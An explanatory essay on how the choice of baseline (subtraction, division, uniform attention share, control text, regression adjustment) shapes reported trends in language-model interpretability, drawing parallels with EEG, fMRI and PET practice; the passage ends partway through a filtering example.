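# Choosing baselines when measuring how internal model signals change over time

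## What a baseline is, in brain recordings and in language models

A baseline is the value, period, condition or model that a researcher compares a measured signal against. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, need one whenever they report that a signal inside a language model grows or shrinks during training, from layer to layer, or as a conversation gets longer. Brain imaging researchers have needed baselines for much longer, because readings from any of their main instruments mean little on their own. In both fields, the choice of baseline can determine whether a signal appears to rise or fall.

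In a hypothetical example, a chatbot's prompt opens with 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) of instructions. One component of the model divides a fixed total of attention across all the text so far. A researcher records the fraction that goes to the instructions when the text is 200, 400 and 800 tokens long.

| | 200 tokens | 400 tokens | 800 tokens | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention share of the instructions | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | falls |
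| Uniform share (an even spread over all tokens) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | |
| Attention share divided by uniform share | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | rises |
| Attention share of a control text in the same place | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 | |
| Attention share minus control | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | flat |

The share of attention on the instructions has halved relative to its first value, so the researcher might report that the instructions lose influence as the text grows. It has doubled relative to the uniform share, which sounds like the opposite finding. A control text of the same length, such as a cake recipe, loses attention at the same pace, so the decline doesn't depend on the text being instructions. All three comparisons are correct, but they measure different things, and readers can't see this from a plot that shows only one.

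Real models produce the same puzzle. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) examined prompts that repeat a word N times and measured how much attention a later position gave to the repeated block. Total attention to the block grew with N in the models trained to predict the next word, but attention per copy fell in all four models that the paper tested this way. Attention per copy would fall as 1/N if a fixed total were split among more copies, so the paper compares each curve with a 1/N line to see whether it falls faster or more slowly.

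### Three brain measurements that need a reference

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage at electrodes on the scalp. A voltage is always a difference between two places, so every EEG channel is one electrode minus a reference. Ideally the reference would be electrically silent, but *The Influence of EEG References on the Analysis of Spatio-Temporal Interrelation Patterns* explains that no place on the human body is. A reference away from the body would not help, because outside fields generally fluctuate at least as much as the microvolt signals on the scalp. Laboratories instead use an ear, the bone behind it (the mastoid) or the tip of the nose, or they subtract the average of all electrodes. That average is a true zero only if the potential over the whole surface of the head sums to zero and the electrodes cover all of it. *Is the Surface Potential Integral of a Dipole in a Volume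 Conductor* questions the first condition and, on the second, cites the EEG researcher Nunez's point that electrodes cannot cover the whole head while it is attached to the body.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects brain activity through its effect on blood oxygen. Haemoglobin without oxygen disturbs the scanner's magnetic field and makes the signal decay faster. When neurons in a region become more active, blood flow there rises more than oxygen use does, so the concentration of oxygen-poor haemoglobin falls and the signal rises. *Assessment of brainstem function and haemodynamics by MRI* stresses that this blood-oxygen (BOLD) signal does not measure neurons directly. According to *Functional Imaging of Autonomic Regulation*, it shows only changes in blood oxygen, not absolute levels, which is why a typical experiment alternates a task with rest. The units are also arbitrary.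 The three most widely used analysis packages scale the raw data differently, and *Confidence Sets for Cohen's d effect size images* adds that even a percentage change depends on the scanner's field strength and settings.

Positron emission tomography (PET) detects radioactivity from a tracer, a labelled molecule that researchers inject because it binds to a target in the brain. In the simplest case, described in *A Review of Molecular Imaging of Glutamate Receptors*, the result is a curve of radioactivity over time, scaled by the injected dose. Some of that radioactivity comes from tracer that has stuck to tissue without binding to its target, and people's livers and kidneys clear the tracer at different rates. Researchers therefore divide the measured uptake by the uptake in a reference region that should contain no target, or they take blood from an artery during the scan. *Synaptic changes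 in psychiatric and neurological disorders* describes the drawbacks of each method. For some tracers, no region is free of the target. *Application of positron emission tomography in psychiatry* reports that stand-in reference regions for one such target, the protein TSPO, had low reliability and validity in healthy people.

### What there is to measure inside a language model

A transformer, the design behind current language models, represents each token as a long vector of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. Every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes as a communication channel shared by all the layers. Each component takes the current vector as input, computes something from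 it and adds the result back in. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reduces one layer to a sum:

$$h_t^{(\ell+1)} = h_t^{(\ell)} + A_t^{(\ell)} + M_t^{(\ell)}$$

where $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream at token position $t$ as it enters layer $\ell$, $A_t^{(\ell)}$ is what attention adds, and $M_t^{(\ell)}$ is what a small feed-forward network, the MLP, adds. Attention brings in information from other positions, and the MLP works on one position at a time. The equation is a sketch, and leaves out for example the steps that rescale the vector before each component. The vector at a given layer and position is what interpretability researchers call an activation.

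Attention happens in parallel units called heads. For each token a head computes a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$, and the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors and the sum runs over every position available to $i$. In a chatbot that means the token itself and everything before it. This function, the softmax, makes each position's weights sum to one. When nothing in the text is relevant the weights still sum to one, and the surplus often collects on an uninformative token, which Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, call a sink. So an attention share has a real zero, as the radioactivity in PET does and an EEG voltage or a BOLD signal does not. But zero is a poor baseline. A head with no preference whatever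 gives each of n tokens a share of 1/n, and 1/n shrinks as the text grows.

Researchers often reduce an activation $h$ to a single number by projecting it onto a direction $u$ of length one, which gives $h \cdot u$. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built such a direction from three open models. They had each model answer 240 questions as its ordinary assistant self and again while playing 275 characters, such as a jester, an oracle and a consultant. They then subtracted the average activation for the fully played characters from the average assistant activation. A high projection means the model is in something like its default persona. The axis already has a baseline built into it, because a different set of characters would give a somewhat different axis. Its units are as arbitrary as those of fMRI. When Lu and colleagues pushed activations along the axis to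 change a model's behaviour, they scaled the push to the average length of the residual stream vector at that layer.

### Four meanings of "over time"

A trend in a language model can run along four different axes, and papers use the vocabulary of time for all of them.

Of the four axes, training steps are the closest to development in an animal, because the model's weights change only along this axis. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed attention heads through training and found abrupt improvements in how well the model told apart the senses of an ambiguous word. These improvements came at the same points where a few heads began to attend from the ambiguous word to the neighbouring word that settles its meaning, such as from "lamb" to "marinated" in "marinated lamb".

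Position in the context means either how far into the text a token is or how far back the thing it depends on is. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) tested models with questions that shared no content words with the item they asked about. The models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly when the item was 1,000 tokens back, but almost none when it was 32,000 or 128,000 tokens back.

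Conversation turns are a coarser unit of time. Lu and colleagues averaged the projection over all tokens in each of the model's turns and found that Llama 3.3 70B moved away from the assistant end of the axis while talking to a simulated user in emotional distress. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work by Li and colleagues, who found significant persona drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. Token position rises with turn number, so comparing turn 2 with turn 20 also means comparing a short text with a long one.

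Layer depth is the exception because it is an order of computation, not a measure of time. Layer 6 needs the output of layer 5, but no time step separates them, and each layer normally has its own weights. The model runs through all its layers for each new token before it starts on the next. Depth can look like time because each layer adds its output to its input, which resembles one step in the numerical solution of a differential equation. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) and *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) both treat depth as time. So do Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) in *Transformer Dynamics*, though they acknowledge that transformers have no inherent dynamics over time. They recorded Llama 3.1 8B twice per layer, before the attention step and before the MLP, and so got 64 "layers" out of 32. The vector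 moved further across the MLP steps than across the attention steps, so its "velocity" depends partly on where the researcher chooses to record it.

### Kinds of baseline

Most comparisons in either field use one of the following, and many combine two.

- An earlier period. In a study of rats, *Somatosensory-evoked response induces extensive diffusivity and kurtosis changes associated with neural activity* divided the BOLD signal by its average over the 14 seconds before stimulation. Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted each unit's value at the first layer before counting how often its path through the layers looped round. That subtraction happens to be harmless, because the count uses only differences between successive layers and any constant cancels.
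- A control condition. An fMRI experimenter might compare a moving picture with a motionless cross. The test sentences in *Start Making Sense(s)* always put the helpful word directly before the ambiguous one, so a head that always favours the preceding token would look like a specialist in word meaning. The paper measured each head's usual attention to the preceding token and subtracted it.
- A whole-system average. This is the average of all electrodes in EEG. For one model, Mistral-7B, *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* divided the attention on an earlier token by the head's mean attention at the same distance, leaving out sinks, so that a value of 1 means no preference.
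- A reference part. *A Multimodal Dataset to Investigate Task-Evoked Negative BOLD Response and Neurodegeneration* divides PET uptake in each region by uptake in the grey matter of the cerebellum. A language-model counterpart would be a stretch of filler inside the same prompt that has no bearing on the task.
- An untreated model, or in medicine an untreated person, such as a volunteer who gets a placebo. Lu and colleagues passed the same role-play answers through Gemma 2 27B as it was before its makers trained it to be an assistant. The main directions of variation between personas came out nearly identical, which suggests that assistant training inherited them.
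- A null model, which shows what the measurement yields when the effect is absent. In brain recordings, researchers can reassign trials to conditions at random and recompute the difference many times. Fernando and Guitchounts shuffled the order of the layers 1,000 times for each unit. Units made about 10.7 loops in the real order and close to none in the shuffled ones. Shuffling also destroys the smooth passage from one layer to the next, though, so the result shows that order matters and leaves open whether an untrained network would loop as well.

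The uniform share in the opening table is a null model that needs no simulation: it is what a head without preferences would produce.

No method of baseline correction is neutral by default. *Analytical methods and experimental approaches for electrophysiological studies of brain oscillations* (Gross, 2014) reports little consensus on when or how to correct for a baseline, and lists options including differences, ratios, percentages and decibels.

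### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

The arithmetic carries over completely. Subtraction and division do the same things to a trend whether the numbers are microvolts or attention weights.

Confounding with time is also a problem in both brain recordings and language models. Researchers studying brain rhythms leave roughly 2 to 10 seconds between stimuli so that activity can return to a constant level, but Gross points out that arousal, attention and expectation change during an experiment and can shift the baseline. In a language model, the confounder is often the length of the text. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) studied how the first word of a model's reasoning (such as "First" or "Alright") affects what comes later. At positions where the choice of first word made more difference, the model also gave that word more attention. Both quantities could change with distance from the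 start for unrelated reasons, so the paper reports each correlation before and after adjusting for token position.

The analogy fails over the source of drift, which is slow change in a signal other than the effect under study. In fMRI, researchers cannot assume that drift comes from the brain. Smith, Lewis and colleagues (1999), in *Investigation of low frequency drift in fMRI signal*, scanned cadavers and a living volunteer, looking for changes slower than about one cycle a minute. Significant drift appeared in 14 to 49 percent of the small volumes that make up the image in cadavers, and in 22 to 62 percent in the volunteer. Lifeless test objects of uneven composition drifted even more. The group concluded that scanner instability may be the major cause. Yan, Zhuo and colleagues, in *Physiological Origin of Low Frequency Drift in BOLD FMRI*, reached the opposite conclusion. After removing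 heartbeat and breathing from their data, they found that drift varied with the scanner's timing in the way the BOLD signal does, and was strongest where a task produced the strongest response. The cadaver scans show that a scanner can produce drift without physiology, but not how much of the drift in a living head comes from the scanner, so both groups may be partly right. This uncertainty still affects users of *A dense longitudinal multimodal single-subject rs-fMRI dataset acquired by self-administered scanning*, which covers one person over 7.5 months. Nobody scanned a test object alongside, so users cannot separate slow hardware changes from changes in the person.

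*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by an interpretability researcher, lists advantages of recording from a model rather than a brain: there is no recording noise or fatigue, and researchers can return to the same neurons and find them unchanged. Seeing a picture slightly changes a brain, so a second viewing starts from a different state, whereas a model can process the same text twice, or the same text with one word altered, from an identical starting state.

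Exact replay needs some care. Computers round when they add, so the order of additions affects the last digits, and that order can depend on how many requests a server is handling at once. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes 1,000 runs of one prompt on a large Qwen model that was set to always choose the most probable next token. The runs produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Once the engineers kept the order of additions constant, all 1,000 runs matched. The effect on activations for a given text seems to be small. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) supports an earlier finding that the number of simultaneous requests barely changes them. Letting the model rewrite its side of a conversation is a larger risk, since one changed word can change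 everything after it. A researcher who wants a true replay should feed in the saved transcript.

With that precaution, slow change in a model's signals reflects real computation, not an instrument artifact. It may still be irrelevant to the question being studied. For example, attention is spread more thinly as a prompt gets longer, but that alone is not evidence that the model has stopped following its instructions. An fMRI researcher who suspects that the scanner is causing slow changes has good reason to apply a high-pass filter, which removes them and keeps fast ones. Applying the same filter to a language model's signals removes part of the model's computation.

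## What the arithmetic of a baseline does to a trend

Most baseline corrections are simpler than filtering out slow change. The researcher subtracts a baseline value from the signal or divides the signal by it. If the baseline is positive and fixed, neither operation can turn a rising curve into a falling one. Subtraction shifts the curve up or down, and division stretches or compresses it vertically. The choice matters when a researcher compares curves with different baselines, or when the baseline changes over time.

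### Subtraction and division can rank two changes differently

If one signal rises from 10 to 12 and another from 20 to 23, the second has risen more in absolute terms (3 versus 2), but the first has risen more relative to its baseline (20% versus 15%). Such reversals are common. When both signals rise, the two methods give opposite rankings whenever the ratio of the changes (here 1.5) lies between 1 and the ratio of the baselines (here 2).

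A moving baseline can do the same to a single trend. In the chatbot example, subtracting the attention to the control text left a flat line. Dividing by it instead gives a rise, from 1.14 to 1.20 to 1.33.

With $x$ for the signal and $b$ for its baseline, the usual corrections are

$$x-b, \qquad \frac{x}{b}, \qquad 10\log_{10}\frac{x}{b}.$$

The last gives decibels, which amount to subtraction on a logarithmic scale because $\log(x/b)=\log x-\log b$. *Single-trial normalization for event-related spectral decomposition reduces sensitivity to noisy trials* (Grandchamp and Delorme, 2011) connects each correction to an assumption about the brain. Subtraction fits if a stimulus adds a certain amount of power (the strength of a rhythm at a given frequency) to whatever is already there, while division fits if the stimulus scales the existing activity by some factor.

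A baseline correction distorts the result if it wrongly assumes how a signal combines with background activity. *The impact of 1/f activity and baseline correction on the results* (Gyurkovics, Clements and colleagues, 2021) describes a rhythm with a power of 2 added to unrelated background activity. Over a background of 5, division gives (2 + 5)/5 = 1.4. Over a background of 8, the same rhythm gives (2 + 8)/8 = 1.25. Two groups with equal responses but different backgrounds would therefore seem to respond differently, and background activity does change with age. In resting recordings from 80 people, the study found no positive correlation within individuals between the background and the alpha rhythm (8 to 12 cycles per second), which supports the view that the two add together. In its simulations, converting to decibels then produced group differences that were not in the simulated signals.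 *WTools* (2025), a software package for infant EEG, subtracts by default for this reason. Subtraction is misleading if activity does scale with the background. When a stimulus doubles all activity, subtraction makes a rise from 5 to 10 look smaller than a rise from 8 to 16.

Whether to subtract a baseline or divide by it depends partly on how the transformer computes the signal. Subtraction suits projections of the residual stream onto a fixed direction, because each layer adds its output to the stream and the projection is therefore a sum of contributions. Projections can also be zero or negative, and percentage changes from such baselines don't make sense. For example, an increase from −1 to 1 is a change of −200%. Division suits attention weights, because extra text shrinks all the older weights in a head by the same factor, as the softmax algebra below shows.

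### Comparing two changes

Economists call the comparison of two changes difference-in-differences. In the notation of Ding and Li (2019), in *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment*, slightly simplified, the estimated effect of a treatment is

$$\hat\tau=(\bar Y_{1,\text{after}}-\bar Y_{1,\text{before}})-(\bar Y_{0,\text{after}}-\bar Y_{0,\text{before}}),$$

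where the bars are averages, group 1 received the treatment and group 0 did not. If the treated group went from 20 to 23 and the untreated group from 10 to 12, the estimate is 3 − 2 = 1. This relies on an assumption of parallel trends: without treatment, the treated group would have changed by as much as the other group did.

But "as much" depends on the scale. If both groups would have changed by the same amount without treatment, the treated group would have reached 22, so the treatment raised it to 23. If they would have changed by the same percentage, it would have reached 24, so the treatment lowered it to 23. The estimate on a logarithmic scale is therefore negative, about −0.04. We can't tell from the four averages which assumption is right, because nobody observed what the treated group would have reached without treatment.

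Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, worked out when the scale stops mattering. For parallel trends to hold on every scale that preserves order, the whole distribution of untreated values has to shift in parallel, which is much stronger than a requirement on averages. In practice this can happen in three ways:

- Treatment is as good as random, so that both groups would have had the same distribution without it.
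- The untreated distribution in each group doesn't change over time.
- Each group is a mixture, in the same proportions, of people who fit the first description and people who fit the second.

Their example of a mixture has young workers, whose untreated earnings are alike in both groups and grow over time, and older workers, whose earnings differ between the groups but stay constant. Average earnings rise by 10.47 in each group, from 22.65 to 33.12 in one and from 51.10 to 61.57 in the other. The average logarithm of earnings also rises by the same amount in both groups, 0.50.

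Data can sometimes rule out this invariance. Roth and Sant'Anna tested it with wages from American states that did and did not raise their minimum wage between 2007 and 2015. If the whole distribution had moved in parallel, the treated states would have ended up with a negative number of workers earning around $5 to $7 an hour, so a researcher who uses those years has to defend a particular scale. When they started from 2010 instead, they found no significant violation, though passing the test doesn't prove that the choice of scale doesn't matter.

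An interpretability researcher can satisfy the first condition by randomly assigning prompts to edited and unedited versions of a model. Comparing how a signal changes in a small model and a large one doesn't guarantee that condition, so the researcher should report the changes on both scales or justify using one.

### A difference in the baseline comes back with its sign reversed

Suppose two conditions, A and B, produce the same signal of 5 after a stimulus. In the baseline period, A happened to be at 2 and B at 1. After subtraction A is at 3 and B at 4, so B now looks larger by exactly the amount by which A was larger before. The general rule takes one line:

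$$(A_t-A_0)-(B_t-B_0)=(A_t-B_t)-(A_0-B_0).$$

Whether this is an error depends on whether the early difference would have lasted. If it came from a lasting offset, A would have ended at 6 and B at 5, and subtraction would correctly give 4 for both. If it was a passing fluctuation, subtraction creates a spurious effect.

Alday (2019), in *How much baseline correction do we need in ERP research?*, found a probable case of the second kind. An event-related potential (ERP) is the average voltage response that follows a stimulus. The data came from an experiment by Tromp and colleagues in which 20 people in virtual reality heard words that matched or did not match what they saw. A mismatch produces a response called the N400 about 400 milliseconds after the word. Tromp and colleagues also reported a later effect, around 600 to 800 milliseconds. Alday noticed a difference between the conditions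 in the baseline period that was too small to tell apart from noise. Subtracting the baseline had carried this difference into the late window. With no correction, the late effect was close to zero over the entire scalp, while the main N400 effect remained with every method.

The same thing can happen when a researcher uses a model's first turn as the baseline for a conversation. Suppose an instruction to play a pirate raises a projection at turn 1, and the effect has worn off by turn 10. Measured as change from turn 1, the projection at turn 10 is lower in the pirate conversation than in an ordinary one. It fell further because it started higher, but the instruction did not leave it lower than it would otherwise have been.

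### Subtraction adds noise unless the baseline predicts the signal

Subtraction also affects how much results scatter from one trial, person or prompt to the next. Let $X$ be the baseline and $Y$ the later signal, both with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $r$ be the correlation between them. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y-X)=\sigma^2+\sigma^2-2r\sigma^2=2(1-r)\,\sigma^2.$$

The variance after subtraction is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only if $r$ is greater than 0.5. With a weaker correlation, subtracting the baseline adds more noise than it removes. Subtracting an uncorrelated baseline doubles the variance.

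A researcher could also subtract just a fraction $\beta$ of the baseline:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y-\beta X)=(1+\beta^2-2\beta r)\,\sigma^2.$$

This variance is a parabola in $\beta$, with its minimum of $(1-r^2)\sigma^2$ at $\beta=r$. No correction ($\beta=0$) and full subtraction ($\beta=1$) are equally far from the minimum when $r=0.5$, so they give the same variance, and 0.5 is the break-even point.

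| Correlation r | No correction | Full subtraction | Best fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

The entries are variances, with $\sigma^2$ set to 1. *Stratification in small randomised clinical trials and analysis of covariance* (2026) makes the same comparison for medical trials, where subtracting the best fraction of the baseline never gives a higher variance than ignoring the baseline, whatever the correlation. In language models, the scatter comes mostly from differences between prompts. The correlation is worth checking there too, because a signal at turn 1 may predict turn 2 well but turn 40 hardly at all.

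Plotting change against starting value can also mislead. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (2019) gives a general formula for the correlation between starting value and change. With equal variances it reduces to $-\sqrt{(1-r)/2}$, where $r$ is the correlation between the early and late values. This is negative for any $r$ below 1, and it is −0.71 if the early and late values are uncorrelated. So if a researcher picks out the attention heads with the highest share early in training and finds that they lost the most, the result may reflect only this arithmetic.

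### Dividing by a noisy baseline pushes the average up

If a signal is always 1 and its baseline is 0.5 on one trial and 1.5 on the next, the ratios of signal to baseline are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33. The signal appears to be a third above baseline, even though it never changed and the baseline also averages 1. This happens because a low baseline raises the ratio more than an equally high one lowers it. For two baselines of $1-d$ and $1+d$, the average ratio is $1/(1-d^2)$, which is about 1.01 when $d$ is 0.1 and 5.26 when $d$ is 0.9.

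The bias can even hide a decline. If the signal drops to 0.8 with the same two baselines, the ratios are 1.6 and 0.53. Their average is 1.07, so a 20% fall appears as a 7% rise. *Pain Related Cortical Oscillations* (2016), citing work by Hu and colleagues, describes this pattern in EEG, where percentage baselines overestimated increases in power and underestimated decreases. Gross adds that the problem was worst when researchers corrected single trials, and absent when they subtracted the mean baseline.

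Grandchamp and Delorme saw the upward bias both in real recordings and in 1,000 simulated trials of pure noise. They attributed it to the skewed distribution of power, which has occasional very high values. Ciuparu and Muresan (2016), in *Sources of bias in single-trial normalization procedures*, attribute it to a more general cause, a correlation between the numerator and the denominator. The numbers above fit their explanation. Written as relative changes, $(x-b)/b$, the two trials have numerators of 0.5 and −0.5 and denominators of 0.5 and 1.5. When the baseline is low, the numerator is high and the denominator is small, and the two errors reinforce each other.

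To fix this, Ciuparu and Muresan join the baseline periods of many trials into one long baseline. In the example, that baseline is 1 and so is the average ratio. However, a few extreme trials can dominate a pooled baseline. Grandchamp and Delorme added a known change to EEG data and made 8.6% of the trials noisy. When they divided by a pooled baseline, they detected about 8% of the affected points. When they first divided each trial by its average over the trial's whole length and then applied the pooled baseline, they detected about 81%, with slightly more false alarms.

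When each trial is divided by its own baseline, a few bad baselines can outweigh all the other trials. Mathôt, Fabius and colleagues (2018), in *Safe and sensible preprocessing and baseline correction of pupil-size data*, simulated 200 recordings of a person's pupil and made the pupil slightly larger in one condition. In two trials of the other condition, a blink fell in the baseline period, so the recorded baseline was tiny. Division gave those two trials values between 40 and 130, when realistic values lay between about 0.3 and 1, and this reversed the overall result. Subtraction distorted the result much less, because it doesn't enlarge an error in the baseline. If a true baseline of 3,000 is recorded as 30, a subtracted value is off by 2,970, but a ratio is off by a factor of 100. Mathôt and colleagues recommend subtraction on single trials. Researchers who want proportions can divide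 afterwards by the average baseline of all trials.

Dividing by the uniform share avoids this bias because the number of tokens is known exactly. Attention to a control text has to be measured and is often small, so dividing by it prompt by prompt is likely to inflate the average.

### Letting the data set the size of the correction

If the best fraction to subtract lies somewhere between nothing and everything, a researcher can estimate it. Alday proposes to leave the later signal uncorrected and enter the baseline as a predictor in a regression:

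$$y=\beta_0+\beta_{c}\,x_{\text{condition}}+\beta_{b}\,x_{\text{baseline}}+\varepsilon.$$

Here $y$ is the signal in the window of interest, $\beta_c$ is the effect of the condition, and $\varepsilon$ is what remains unexplained. Setting $\beta_b=1$ and moving the baseline to the left-hand side gives $y-x_{\text{baseline}}$, which is ordinary subtraction. Setting $\beta_b=0$ removes the baseline, so there is no correction. Fitting the regression gives the $\beta_b$ that best matches the data, which may be below 0 or above 1. The same equation covers decibels if the signal and the baseline are replaced by their logarithms.

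In the virtual reality data, the fitted weight for the N400 window was −0.2. Full subtraction uses a weight of +1, so it would have moved the signal in the wrong direction. Alday also fitted a Bayesian version with a very strong prior centred on 1, and the estimate was still a small negative number. This result shouldn't be generalised, because high-pass filters had already removed much of the slow drift from these recordings, and Alday expects unfiltered ones to need more correction.

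The method has assumptions of its own:

- The later signal depends on the baseline along a straight line, and the leftover scatter is about equally large in all conditions.
- The weight is the same in every condition, unless the researcher adds a term that lets it differ. Each added term takes more data to estimate, and the method works best on single trials.
- Someone has chosen a sensible baseline period. The regression can shrink the weight of a bad one but can't propose a better one, and it doesn't remove drift within a trial.
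- The condition has not already affected the baseline. In a chatbot, the system prompt comes before the first turn, so a researcher who adjusts for turn 1 also removes part of the effect of that prompt.

When groups differ at the start, the weight can matter a great deal. Ding and Li show that the regression estimate differs from difference-in-differences only in this one number:

$$\hat\tau=(\bar Y_{1,\text{after}}-\bar Y_{0,\text{after}})-\hat\beta\,(\bar Y_{1,\text{before}}-\bar Y_{0,\text{before}}).$$

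For the groups that went from 20 to 23 and from 10 to 12, the estimated effect is $11-10\hat\beta$, which is 1 when the weight $\hat\beta$ is 1 and 6 when it is 0.5. Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, while the regression assumes that units with the same starting value have the same prospects, whichever group they are in. If either assumption holds, and under two mild conditions that researchers can check in their data, the true effect lies between the two estimates. If neither holds, it may lie outside them. *The Ancova model for comparing two groups* (2025) repeats Lord's warning that the two analyses test different hypotheses, so one can show an effect where the other shows none even when both are calculated correctly.

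Random assignment removes most of this conflict. According to *Statistical analysis of two arm randomized pre-post designs with one post-treatment measurement* (2021), all the usual estimates are then unbiased and differ only in precision. With a language model, a researcher can eliminate the baseline difference entirely by replaying a saved transcript with one word changed halfway through. Every activation before the edit is identical in the two runs, so the weight no longer affects the estimate.

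### Shares that must sum to one

Unlike voltages, the attention weights at each position sum to one, so if one part of the text gains attention, the rest must lose the same amount. If attention to the first token rises from 0.3 to 0.5, attention to everything else must fall from 0.7 to 0.5, and listing both changes counts one finding twice. The constraint also affects correlations. When $k$ shares sum to one and have equal variance, the average correlation between pairs is $-1/(k-1)$, because their sum has zero variance. For three parts of a prompt, that is −0.5, even without any competition between them.

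The uniform share corrects for the length of the text. If a part contains $m$ of the $n$ available tokens, its uniform share is $m/n$. Enrichment is the actual share divided by the uniform share, so a value of 1 means no preference. To see what enrichment does and does not correct, write $s_j$ for the score that token $j$ brings to the softmax, so that its weight is $a_j=e^{s_j}/Z$, with $Z$ the sum of $e^{s}$ over all available tokens. For a part $S$ of the text,

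$$\text{enrichment}=\frac{\sum_{j\in S}a_j}{m/n}=\frac{\text{average of } e^{s}\text{ over } S}{\text{average of } e^{s}\text{ over all } n\text{ tokens}}.$$

Enrichment compares a token with the rest of the text, so adding text leaves it unchanged only if the new tokens have the same average $e^{s}$ as the old ones. Suppose three tokens have $e^{s}$ values of 4, 2 and 2. The first has a share of 0.5 and an enrichment of 1.5. Adding a fourth token with a value of 8 lowers the first token's share to 0.25 and its enrichment to 1, although its score has not changed. Adding low-scoring filler raises enrichment instead. A sink that keeps half of all attention has an enrichment of 50 among 100 tokens and 500 among 1,000.

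The ratio of two weights in the same head avoids this:

$$\log\frac{a_i}{a_j}=\log\frac{e^{s_i}/Z}{e^{s_j}/Z}=s_i-s_j.$$

The denominator $Z$ cancels. In the small example, the first token has twice the weight of the second both before and after the fourth arrives.

This allows a third reading of the chatbot example, in which the instructions' share fell from 0.40 to 0.20 while their enrichment doubled. At 200 tokens, the 100 tokens of other text have the remaining 0.60. Suppose that at 800 tokens those 100 have 0.30 and the 600 new tokens have 0.50. The ratio of the instructions' share to the original other text's share is then two to three at both lengths, so every original token's score could have stayed the same. On this reading, the share fell because there was more text, and the enrichment rose because the new text received less attention per token than the old.

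The log ratio, however, doesn't measure the size of the weights. Weights of 0.0002 and 0.0001 have the same ratio as 0.5 and 0.25, but tokens with weights as small as the first pair usually contribute very little to the head's output. In a real model, each new reading position adds text and has its own query, so the scores themselves also change. A shift in the log ratio then reflects a real change in relative preference, though distance alone may have caused it.

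The cancellation also fails for averages over heads. Suppose one head gives two tokens 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.4, so both tokens average 0.3. If longer text dilutes the first head tenfold and leaves the second alone, the averages become 0.12 and 0.21. The second token seems to gain on the first, even though the ratio between them is unchanged in each head. To keep the cancellation, researchers have to compute the log ratio in each head before averaging.

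### What each comparison is invariant to

The table shows what happens to each result under four changes that may be unrelated to the effect under study. The last change, a drifting baseline, is a practical concern in EEG, where *Revisiting Post-stimulus Theta Activity* (2026) found that a stimulus changes the background spectrum itself.

In the first two rows, the context column applies when the signal and baseline are attention weights in the same head at the same position. In the last three rows, the offset and the multiplication apply to the scores, because adding a constant to the weights would stop them from summing to one.

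| Result | Same offset added to every value | Every value multiplied by one positive number | Context grows, old scores stay the same | Baseline drifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal minus baseline | same | size changes, sign stays | shrinks, sign stays | changes |
| Signal divided by baseline | changes | same | same | changes |
| Difference-in-differences | same | size changes, sign stays | changes | same if both groups drift by the same amount |
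| Difference-in-differences on logarithms | changes | same | same if both groups are diluted equally | same if both groups drift by the same factor |
| Regression-adjusted difference | same | size changes, sign stays | changes | same if both groups drift by the same amount |
| Attention share | same | changes | falls | has no baseline |
| Enrichment | same | changes | same only if new tokens draw average weight | uniform share moves only with the context |
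| Log ratio of two weights in one head | same | size changes, sign stays | same | changes if the reference token's score changes |

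## Simulations with a known answer: how removing drift can create effects

Baseline drift can change almost every comparison described so far, so EEG researchers usually try to remove it before measuring anything. In LibreTexts' *Exercise Filtering Out Low Frequency Drifts from the EEG*, the voltage at most electrodes drifts by well over 100 microvolts in 400 seconds, mainly because the electrodes pick up electrical potentials from the skin, while the effects researchers look for are often around 2 microvolts.

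In a real recording, it is hard to tell whether removing the drift has also changed the effect, because nobody knows what the response would have looked like without drift. If two corrections give different results, there is no way to tell from the recording which is right. Researchers who simulate a signal know the answer, so if they put in one effect and get two back, they know the correction created the second. They can also add a simulated response to a real recording, which keeps the noise realistic. *The HAPPE plus Event-Related (HAPPE+ER) software* describes a test of this kind. In clean recordings, the added peaks came out at 99.68% of their true size on average, so the developers could judge each cleaning method by how close it came to the true values.

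### How a filter turns one hump into a hump with two dips

A high-pass filter removes slow changes from a signal and keeps fast ones. The border between the two is the filter's cut-off, often defined as the frequency at which the filter halves the signal's amplitude. A filter with a cut-off of 0.1 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) mainly removes changes that take more than ten seconds per cycle.

A very simple high-pass filter smooths the recording until only slow changes remain, treats the smooth curve as drift and subtracts it. If the smoothing averages each value with the two before it and the two after it, the filtered signal is

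$$y_t = x_t-\tfrac{1}{5}\,(x_{t-2}+x_{t-1}+x_t+x_{t+1}+x_{t+2}).$$

Suppose the true signal is flat except for one hump.

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
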